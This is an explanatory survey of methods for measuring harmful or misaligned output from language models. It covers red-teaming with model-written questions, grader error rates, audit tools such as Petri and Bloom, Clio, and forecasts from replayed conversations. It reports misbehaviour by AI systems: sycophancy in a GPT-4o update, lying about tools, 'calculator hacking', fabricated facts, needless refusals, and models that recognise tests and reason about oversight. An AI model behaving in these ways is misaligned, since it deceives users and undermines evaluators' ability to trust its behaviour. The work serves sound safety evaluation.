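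The expected maximum measures how bad the worst output is, not how common bad outputs are, and it rises with the number of outputs. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. For half of the innocuous prompts, at least one of GPT-3's 25 endings was toxic. If every innocuous prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance of toxicity per ending would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.5^(1/25)). Prompts differ in risk, so the true average must be higher, but the 50% figure alone does not show how much higher. Even 2.7% would be too high for most products. *GLaM* (2021), which tested another model on the same prompts, describes one toxic suggestion in 100 as probably very problematic.

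In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions to test another, instead of using a collection of sentences. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, for both roles. Gopher wrote 500,000 conversational questions and then answered them, using a prompt that described how a chatbot should behave. A smaller classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

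The researchers sorted the questions that drew these replies into 100 clusters to see which subjects they covered. In one cluster, the questions asked what the chatbot would do if its actions had no consequences, and it tended to play along. It tended to answer vulgarly when questions in other clusters asked about embarrassing moments or favourite things. Perez and colleagues suggested giving the model more examples of a speaker who rejects a premise. But the clusters contain only questions that drew bad replies, so they have the zebra problem.

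The researchers also looked for groups of people whom the chatbot discussed offensively, without listing the groups in advance. The model proposed 10,000 group names and 100,000 question templates with a blank for the group, so they could ask the same questions about every group. Replies about white men and "Caucasians" were offensive unusually often, while those about Jain people and Sufi Muslims were mostly favourable. Perez and colleagues attributed this to the chatbot's instructions, which seemed to make it favour minorities whose values matched them. Few people would have thought to check for offensive replies about white men. The list of groups also included gnomes and "people who like brunch", and the researchers recommend the method only for finding candidates that a person then reviews.

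In the running example, three of 30 answers about one religious minority were offensive. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 26%, and the questions about this minority may have been more provocative than the rest. A developer who asked the same few hundred questions about several minorities could rule out both chance and differences in the questions as explanations for the result.

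Unwanted content is not always offensive. When Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number, and 479 of the numbers also appeared in the training data. One was a hospital's number, which the chatbot gave as its own. A simple program can find every phone number in a set of replies, but someone has to read the exchange to tell whether the reply should include it.

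The chatbots in these early studies had not learned to refuse requests. Current ones have, so developers now check whether a model still produces unwanted content in some subjects or languages, and whether it refuses harmless requests. Language models now do much of the grading that small classifiers used to do, and many tests now consist of whole conversations. One reason to test whole conversations is an early finding by Perez and colleagues that offensive replies became more common as a provocative conversation went on, and that one offensive reply made another more likely.

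### When the event is rarer than the grader's mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of unwanted replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 replies are unwanted, a rate of 0.1%, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 90 of the 100 unwanted replies and 999 (1%) of the 99,900 acceptable replies. Only 8% of the 1,089 flagged replies are unwanted, and the share of all replies that it flags, 1.09%, is about eleven times the true rate.

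The same grader looks very accurate on a test full of provocative requests. If 10% of the replies are unwanted, 91% of its flags are correct. A developer who checks a grader only on such a test could be badly misled by its results on ordinary traffic.

The true rate can be worked out from the flagged share if the developer knows how often the grader errs. Writing π for the true rate,

observed rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity),

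and solving for π gives

π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

For rare events, a small error in the estimated specificity causes a large error in the corrected rate. If the true specificity is 99% but the developer believes it is 99.1%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the developer believes it is 98.9%, the formula gives a negative number. To estimate the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, someone would have to check the grader on about 38,000 acceptable replies.

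It usually takes less work to have people read everything the grader flags. Perez and colleagues recommend using a classifier with many false positives only to find candidates, which people or other classifiers then check. In the example, readers would go through 1,089 flagged replies and find 90 real cases, so the rate is at least 0.09%. The ten cases the grader missed are harder to find among the 98,911 replies it passed. If people read a random 1,000 of those, they would find no unwanted replies about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the passed replies could then still be unwanted, and the developer could say only that the overall rate is probably between 0.09% and 0.4%. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more of the missed cases but give people more false alarms to read.

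Graders can also create false differences between groups. Suppose 0.5% of the answers about each of two minorities are offensive, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% for both. If its specificity is 99% for answers about one minority and 97% for answers about the other, it will flag 1.4% of the first set and 3.4% of the second. The developer would see a blind spot that does not exist. Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity classifiers make this kind of mistake by overestimating toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and in text written in African American English. This bias would not easily explain why Gopher's replies about white men scored so badly, since it works in the other direction.

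A grader trained on human writing may also be less accurate on a model's writing. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, and their ratings agreed with Perspective API's on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs.

### Whose judgement counts

Sensitivity and specificity are defined only if each reply either is or isn't offensive. In practice, whether a reply is offensive is somebody's opinion, and Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that people's identity influences what they perceive as hate speech.

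*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) studied gestures, whose offensiveness clearly differs between countries. Crossed fingers, for example, mean good luck in the United States but can be deeply offensive to women in parts of Vietnam. The researchers collected 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries, and had about five people from the surrounding region rate each pair as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive. The raters judged whether others there might take offence, not whether they would themselves.

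Even so, they often disagreed. Of the 288 pairs, 221 received an offensive rating from at least one person and 165 received a "not offensive" rating from at least one, so at least 98 received both from people in the same region. Yerukola and colleagues counted a gesture as offensive if three people rated it hateful, offensive or rude, or if even one rated it hateful, rather than taking a majority vote. This rule gives extra weight to the people a gesture might target, which seems right for a safety test, but another rule would have changed the answer key and every model's error rates.

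The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, mostly flagged too many gestures as offensive. Given a picture of a gesture and the name of a country, GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive pairs but also 58% of the inoffensive ones. If one pair in ten were offensive, only 14% of its flags would be correct. Some of the false alarms may be gestures that two of the five raters considered offensive, since the three-person rule counts those as inoffensive. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, flagged 99% of both the offensive and the inoffensive pairs, so its ratings did not distinguish between them.

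The errors also varied by region. Llama 3.2 11B Vision judged 65% of gestures correctly in American contexts and 48% elsewhere. A model could also recognise a gesture as offensive when asked to rate it and still recommend it. The researchers showed GPT-4o gestures that are harmless in the United States and asked whether they could use them with their American meaning, such as wishing someone luck, in countries where they are offensive. GPT-4o answered wrongly 83% of the time. Testing only whether the model could classify gestures would have missed this problem.

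### Insults in Bangla

The gesture study used only English. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on insults native to Bangla, many of them idioms whose literal translation would not sound offensive. Five native speakers rated the severity of 100 insults from 1 to 5 and agreed closely (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). For 53 of the insults, the researchers also found an English expression with the same force.

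The study used six protocols. In the first, a student says someone has called him a certain word and asks what it means. In the second, the models rate how offensive each word is. The next three repeat the request for an explanation with changes to the spelling, the instructions or the model's role. In the last, two models argue with each other for 16 turns.

| Model | Bangla insults explained correctly | English insults explained correctly | Bangla insults rated, of 100 | Average severity rating |
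|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 94% | 98% | 100 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 91% | 100% | 100 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 96% | 100 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91% | 94% | 100 | 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79% | 96% | 22 | 2.9 |

Native Bangla speakers gave the insults an average rating of 3.0, so most of the models rated them as more offensive than the speakers did. For individual phrases, the models erred in both directions. They gave 4.5 to a phrase that means "go trip and fall", which people gave the mildest possible rating, and 3.0 to a graphic threat that people gave the most severe rating. They also did not always rate "atheist" and "polytheist" as offensive, though both can be serious insults in Bangla. The models seem to have reacted more to crude vocabulary than to how a phrase affects the person who hears it.

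A developer who used a language model to grade Bangla text would get false alarms about harmless slang and miss some threats. The correction for grader error would also fail if the developer had measured the grader's sensitivity and specificity in English. The smaller models in this study are cheap, so a company might well choose models like them to grade millions of replies.

The study's headline claim is weaker because it counts repeating an insult as a failure, although the student has asked what the word means and a good answer usually repeats it. Habib and colleagues call this repetition a failure of "containment", and on the first protocol it happened 92.8% of the time in both languages. They conclude that safety training does not follow meaning, because the models understood Bangla less well but repeated the insults just as often. The 92.8% figure is weak evidence of how often these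 models would produce abuse unprompted.

The arguments between models come closer to measuring that. In 0.68% of 3,110 dialogues, or about 21, a model introduced an insult that was not in the prompt. This rate is low, given that each model had been told that the other insulted it. Individual cases also provide some evidence of uneven caution. Three of the five models repeated a severe racial slur when explaining it in English, and all five repeated its Bangla counterpart. However, with only five models, each one changes the percentage by 20 points.

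### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would never produce an offensive reply, so a rate of unwanted content means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. In the Bangla study, for example, gpt-oss-120b declined to rate 78 of the 100 insults, which would make it nearly useless to a company that moderates Bangla comments. On a larger set of 501 expressions, refusals to explain were concentrated on sexually explicit insults, and there were none for several insults that describe a community as uncivilised or less than human. Habib and colleagues see the lack of refusals for these dehumanising insults as the failure, but for someone who wants to understand an insult they have received, the failure is the refusals.

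When harmful requests are rare, wrongful refusals can easily outnumber rightful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model refuses 1% of harmless requests, then out of every 100,000 requests it will refuse 999 harmless ones and at most 100 harmful ones.

Developers now commonly report both errors: answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The system card released with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has separate tests for harmful and benign requests. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on unsafe requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Improvement on both is more convincing than improvement on one, because a developer can always reduce either error by allowing more of the other. It still doesn't show which subjects and languages account for the remaining errors.

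The problem can be large within a single subject. Claude Fable 5 hands some biology questions to a less capable model as a precaution, and these had included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update cut such handovers by about 85%. A developer would also want to know how the share of dangerous questions that the safeguards catch changed.

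### Audits in which one model questions another

Some unwanted behaviour appears only after several turns, and writing realistic conversations by hand is slow. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this work with three language models. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model uses it to invent a user, write the target model's system prompt and hold a conversation with the target, making up the results whenever the target uses a tool such as email. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently. A judge model then scores the transcript.

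The output is a set of scores, with transcripts for people to read. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor can use more than 170 ready-made seeds, with up to 30 turns each. One seed tests whether the target flatters a user who is having a manic episode. The judge can score each transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 qualities, and must cite particular messages to justify each score.

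Reading the transcripts can reveal patterns that the scores don't show. In Anthropic's first trial, which tested 14 models on 111 seeds, some models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing. When the researchers then changed the scenario one feature at a time, models reported less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act or if the company's leaders were not involved. But some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets, which suggests that they were following a familiar story more than judging the harm.

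Like the yield of a search, the scores do not estimate how common a behavior is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors to run each of 181 seeds on every target and three judges to score the 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Averaging over several auditors and judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. But the average score for deception, for example, depends on how many seeds give the target a reason to deceive, and Anthropic describes that number as largely arbitrary. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds.

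Targets may also behave better because they recognise a test. Petri 2.0 added more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before sending them. Together, these changes cut the rate of displayed test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, though the measure covers only explicitly stated suspicions. The changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour appear later and among more mundane material. Some targets overlooked them, so a lower score could mean that the target missed the opportunity to misbehave.

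In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), so that the results would not depend on a company that makes models. Petri's third version, released at the same time, can run tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software, which should make the tests harder for models to recognise.

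### Measuring one behaviour in depth

Petri searches widely, but a developer who already suspects a particular fault needs many tests of that fault. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool for this. A model reads the developer's description of a behaviour and works out what would count as an example. It then writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out and plays the user in each one. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

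Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours on 16 models, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Offensive language was not among the four, but Bloom works from a written description, so a developer could ask it for conversations that might lead a model to insult a religious minority.

To test Bloom, researchers gave Claude models secret instructions to show one of ten odd habits, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for every habit except self-promotion. In the self-promotion transcripts, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one, so finding no difference was correct.

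The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. These two models probably had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying their mistakes. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores, where agreement matters for a rate based on a threshold.

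That is reasonable evidence that the judge can rank conversations, but 40 transcripts are far too few to correct a low elicitation rate for the judge's errors. Suppose 30 of them had been free of the behaviour and the judge had flagged none of those 30. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%, so a measured elicitation rate of 5% could be due entirely to false alarms. People would have to read the flagged conversations to check.

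A low rate can also mean that the model playing the user failed to elicit the behavior. Gupta and colleagues ran the same scenarios with different models in that role. With most of them, an ordinary model and one instructed to become increasingly peppy scored about six points apart on the 10-point scale. With GPT-5 as the user, they scored about one point apart. The choice of model also affects the content of Bloom's questions. When asked to write political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while other models wrote more partisan ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise anyone who quotes a Bloom result to publish the full configuration with it.

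## Evidence from real conversations

To work out how common a fault is in use, a developer needs to know how often the model fails on each kind of request and how often users make such requests. Tests can measure the failure rates, but the mix of requests has to come from records of real conversations, which may also contain kinds of request that nobody thought to test. Users tell chatbots private things, such as details of their illnesses and debts, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Developers therefore have language models read the conversations and report only the patterns.

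### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system of the same name that Anthropic built for this. Clio first records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. It counts some directly, such as the number of messages, and uses a language model to answer questions about others, such as what task the user wants done. It then embeds the answers to one of these questions and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones. The analyst can also compare clusters on the other facets, for example to see which topics Claude refuses most often. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

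Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. Another model then reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. When Tamkin and colleagues checked a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final output.

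To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had a model write 19,476 conversations in several languages from a known list of topics. Clio placed 94% under the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations often fit a single topic less neatly than these. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster.

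### Errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to flag conversations that may break its rules. To look for mistakes by these classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. In clusters where they disagreed, the classifiers may have made errors.

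The classifiers flagged many conversations in some clusters that gave little cause for concern. They often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also flagged programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

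These findings are good leads, but they don't measure the classifiers' error rates. The researchers treated the concern score as correct, but both the score and the classifiers are automatic graders, and a disagreement shows only that one of them is wrong. The researchers looked for false alarms by clustering only flagged conversations, so they can't tell what share of all requests for CV help the classifiers flag. The 69% of roleplay conversations that the classifiers passed may include many harmless ones, because a cluster's title may not fit every conversation in it.

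A developer can act on leads from real conversations without reusing the conversations themselves. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying they reduced needless refusals by looking at the topics Clio had found and producing new training data on them, partly by hiring people to write it.

When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts this way, which were producing keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation in the cluster broke the rules, so a grader reading them one at a time would have passed them all.

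### Later studies and what cluster sizes mean

Researchers have since used Clio to study education, the economy and health. According to the *Clio* entry in an online index of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks the model prefers. A developer could build an accuracy test the same way, so that its questions resemble what users ask.

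Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies in which outside groups chose the questions. The groups were from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study used a tool now called Anthropic Insights and covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations people were delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. A developer deciding which weak spot to fix first needs to know where people delegate such work, as well as the error rates.

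The pilot also showed how easily such a tool can exaggerate faults. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one each time, however small. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour descriptions of harm, so a title may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The published accuracy figures cover the topics of conversations but not judgements about the model's behaviour. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. It recommends using a classifier with fixed categories for that, and using the clusters to see what each category contains.

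### An update that users liked

A developer can draw the wrong conclusions from records of use by measuring the wrong thing in them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

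According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of the model generally did well in the standard evaluations before launch, including those of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no measurements to weigh against the good results, and OpenAI launched the new version.

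None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The A/B test could not make up for this, because users tend to rate a flattering model well, and their approval helped the model pass its review. The update's training had also rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy.

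OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would block a launch over such problems even when the metrics look good. Grading a few thousand of the new model's replies for flattery would probably have caught the problem, but a developer would first have had to think of checking for it.

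### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers would rather have evidence from real conversations before they release a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to get this evidence at OpenAI. They take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, keep each message and everything before it, and discard the rest. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and graders measure the share of replies that contain each known kind. This share is the forecast of how often that kind will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the same graders measure real conversations with it to check the forecast.

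In the running example, where one answer in 10,000 is an insult to the religious minority, replaying 200,000 conversations would produce about 20 such insults. The developer could find them by grading the answers for hate, without knowing beforehand that the model insults this minority.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of unwanted content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 did all the grading.

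They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real requests chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored 0% on them, so they could not predict any change. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, which matter less, the challenging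 prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct against 8.

The typical error is a better guide to the accuracy of the forecast rates than their correlation with the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates.

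The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
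| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, a far larger error than would have come from assuming that the rate had not changed. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, so the largest errors made the model look safer than it was. The forecast for emotional reliance, one of the categories closest to the sycophancy of 2025, was a third of the actual rate.

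Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the claim that simulation would beat last time's rates, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If the graders find K cases in N replies, a forecast of p gets the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The average depends mostly on two common categories, because this score gives them the most weight. Simulation gained a great deal by predicting that lying about tools would triple, and lost slightly more by underestimating fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts it would have had the better average. The study therefore gives no good evidence of an overall advantage, but it is too small to rule one out.

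Simulation had a smaller error than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by that much.

The comparison with challenging prompts is also less conclusive than it looks. Simulation gave the closer estimate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, and they later corrected two errors in the data for the alternatives. The original forecasts, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either alternative (p = 0.13 for the challenging prompts and 0.64 for the previous rates). The researchers disclose this and say that the 0.047 result should not count as confirmation.

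The same graders produced the forecasts and the actual rates for all these figures, so a good match shows only that the method predicts what the graders will flag. At rates of 10 or 20 in 100,000, many of the flags behind both the forecasts and the actual rates could be false alarms, as with any grader of rare events.

### Errors from the environment and from the mix of conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the test system differs from the one people use, or because people ask the new model different things than they asked the old one. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations that users had held with the new model. This replay uses the same model and the same kinds of conversation as actual use, so any difference between its rate and the actual rate must come from the test system. If its rate also differs from the rate when replaying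 the old model's conversations, that difference must come from the change in what people ask.

Suppose the new model shows some behaviour in 30 of every 100,000 real replies. Replaying its own conversations gives 10, and replaying the old model's gives 15. The environment lowers the estimate by a factor of three, while using the older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate.

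For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the production system, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a software mismatch is easier to correct than a change in what people ask. But they measured the actual rates only from one to three weeks after release, and the error from changes in what people ask could grow later if people slowly learn to use a model for new things.

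The actual rate also changes over time. For a typical category, it varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes in the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably work better than their method of sampling from a long period.

### Behaviours that nobody has listed

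The 20 categories do not include flattery, so detecting a repeat of the GPT-4o release might depend on the audit for new behaviours. The evidence that this audit works comes from one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found afterwards that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was easy to find.

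For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new behaviours. The researchers assumed that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, a new behaviour at that rate or higher is therefore unlikely.

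Replays can't reliably detect rarer behaviours. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at one in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour that rare would be missing from 37% of samples of 200,000. Replays also contain few examples of narrow kinds of request. If one request in 10,000 concerns law in Bangla, 200,000 conversations contain about 20 such requests, enough to measure only a very large weakness. The developer still needs a separate test for these requests, and can then use the records to decide how much weight to give the result.

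### Tests that models recognise as tests

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking real, because almost all of their content is real. Models may behave better in tests they recognise, so Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 many transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, and for any reasoning about how others would grade or oversee it.

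| Source of the transcript | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

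The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test, not whether it was thinking about one at the time. The model relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and also mistook some real users' homework requests for tests. The other columns are better evidence of a problem. In the tests of scheming, more than a quarter of the transcripts contained explicit suspicion of being tested, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how the model treats users.

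Models suspect a test slightly less often in replays than in real conversations. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models start to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that the simulated environment may reproduce fewer of these surprises.

The problem persists in newer models. The news site Transformer reports that the evaluator Apollo found higher rates of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

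### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying conversations is much harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Researchers can't restore all of these to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm researchers want to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of some online services. They then gave another copy of GPT-5.4, the judge, a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these resources, the judge picked the simulated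 one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. A different judge might do better, because the simulator and judge were the same model and the researchers had tuned the instructions for both.

OpenAI has since used the method in a release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to 0% in a scenario built to tempt the model, but only by a factor of two or three in realistic work environments. A developer who saw only the result from the constructed scenario might think that the problem had disappeared.

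### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to the models in return for sharing their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting rates of misalignment with the actual rates in ChatGPT.

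On average, the predictions were wrong by a factor of roughly three for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11, and their correlation with the actual rates was 0.65. This is better than one might expect from chats that were two to three years old. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these chats at a rate similar to the real one, although the models that originally took part in them could not have behaved that way. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models was better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

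The predictions were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This figure may describe differences in absolute rates, which would be large partly because several of these behaviours are among the most common. It cannot refer to the same kind of error as the threefold average. An exactly right prediction has an error factor of 1, so if six of the 19 categories had factors 37 times those of the rest, the average would be at least 12. Predictions for the six categories were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score. Weak results for these categories make sense because WildChat's chats are mostly short and involve no tools.

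Outsiders also can't see most models' private reasoning, which the graders used to judge dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but predictions of whether a model was concealing uncertainty became about three times worse.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 of the prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool in which one model plays out invented scenarios with another. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

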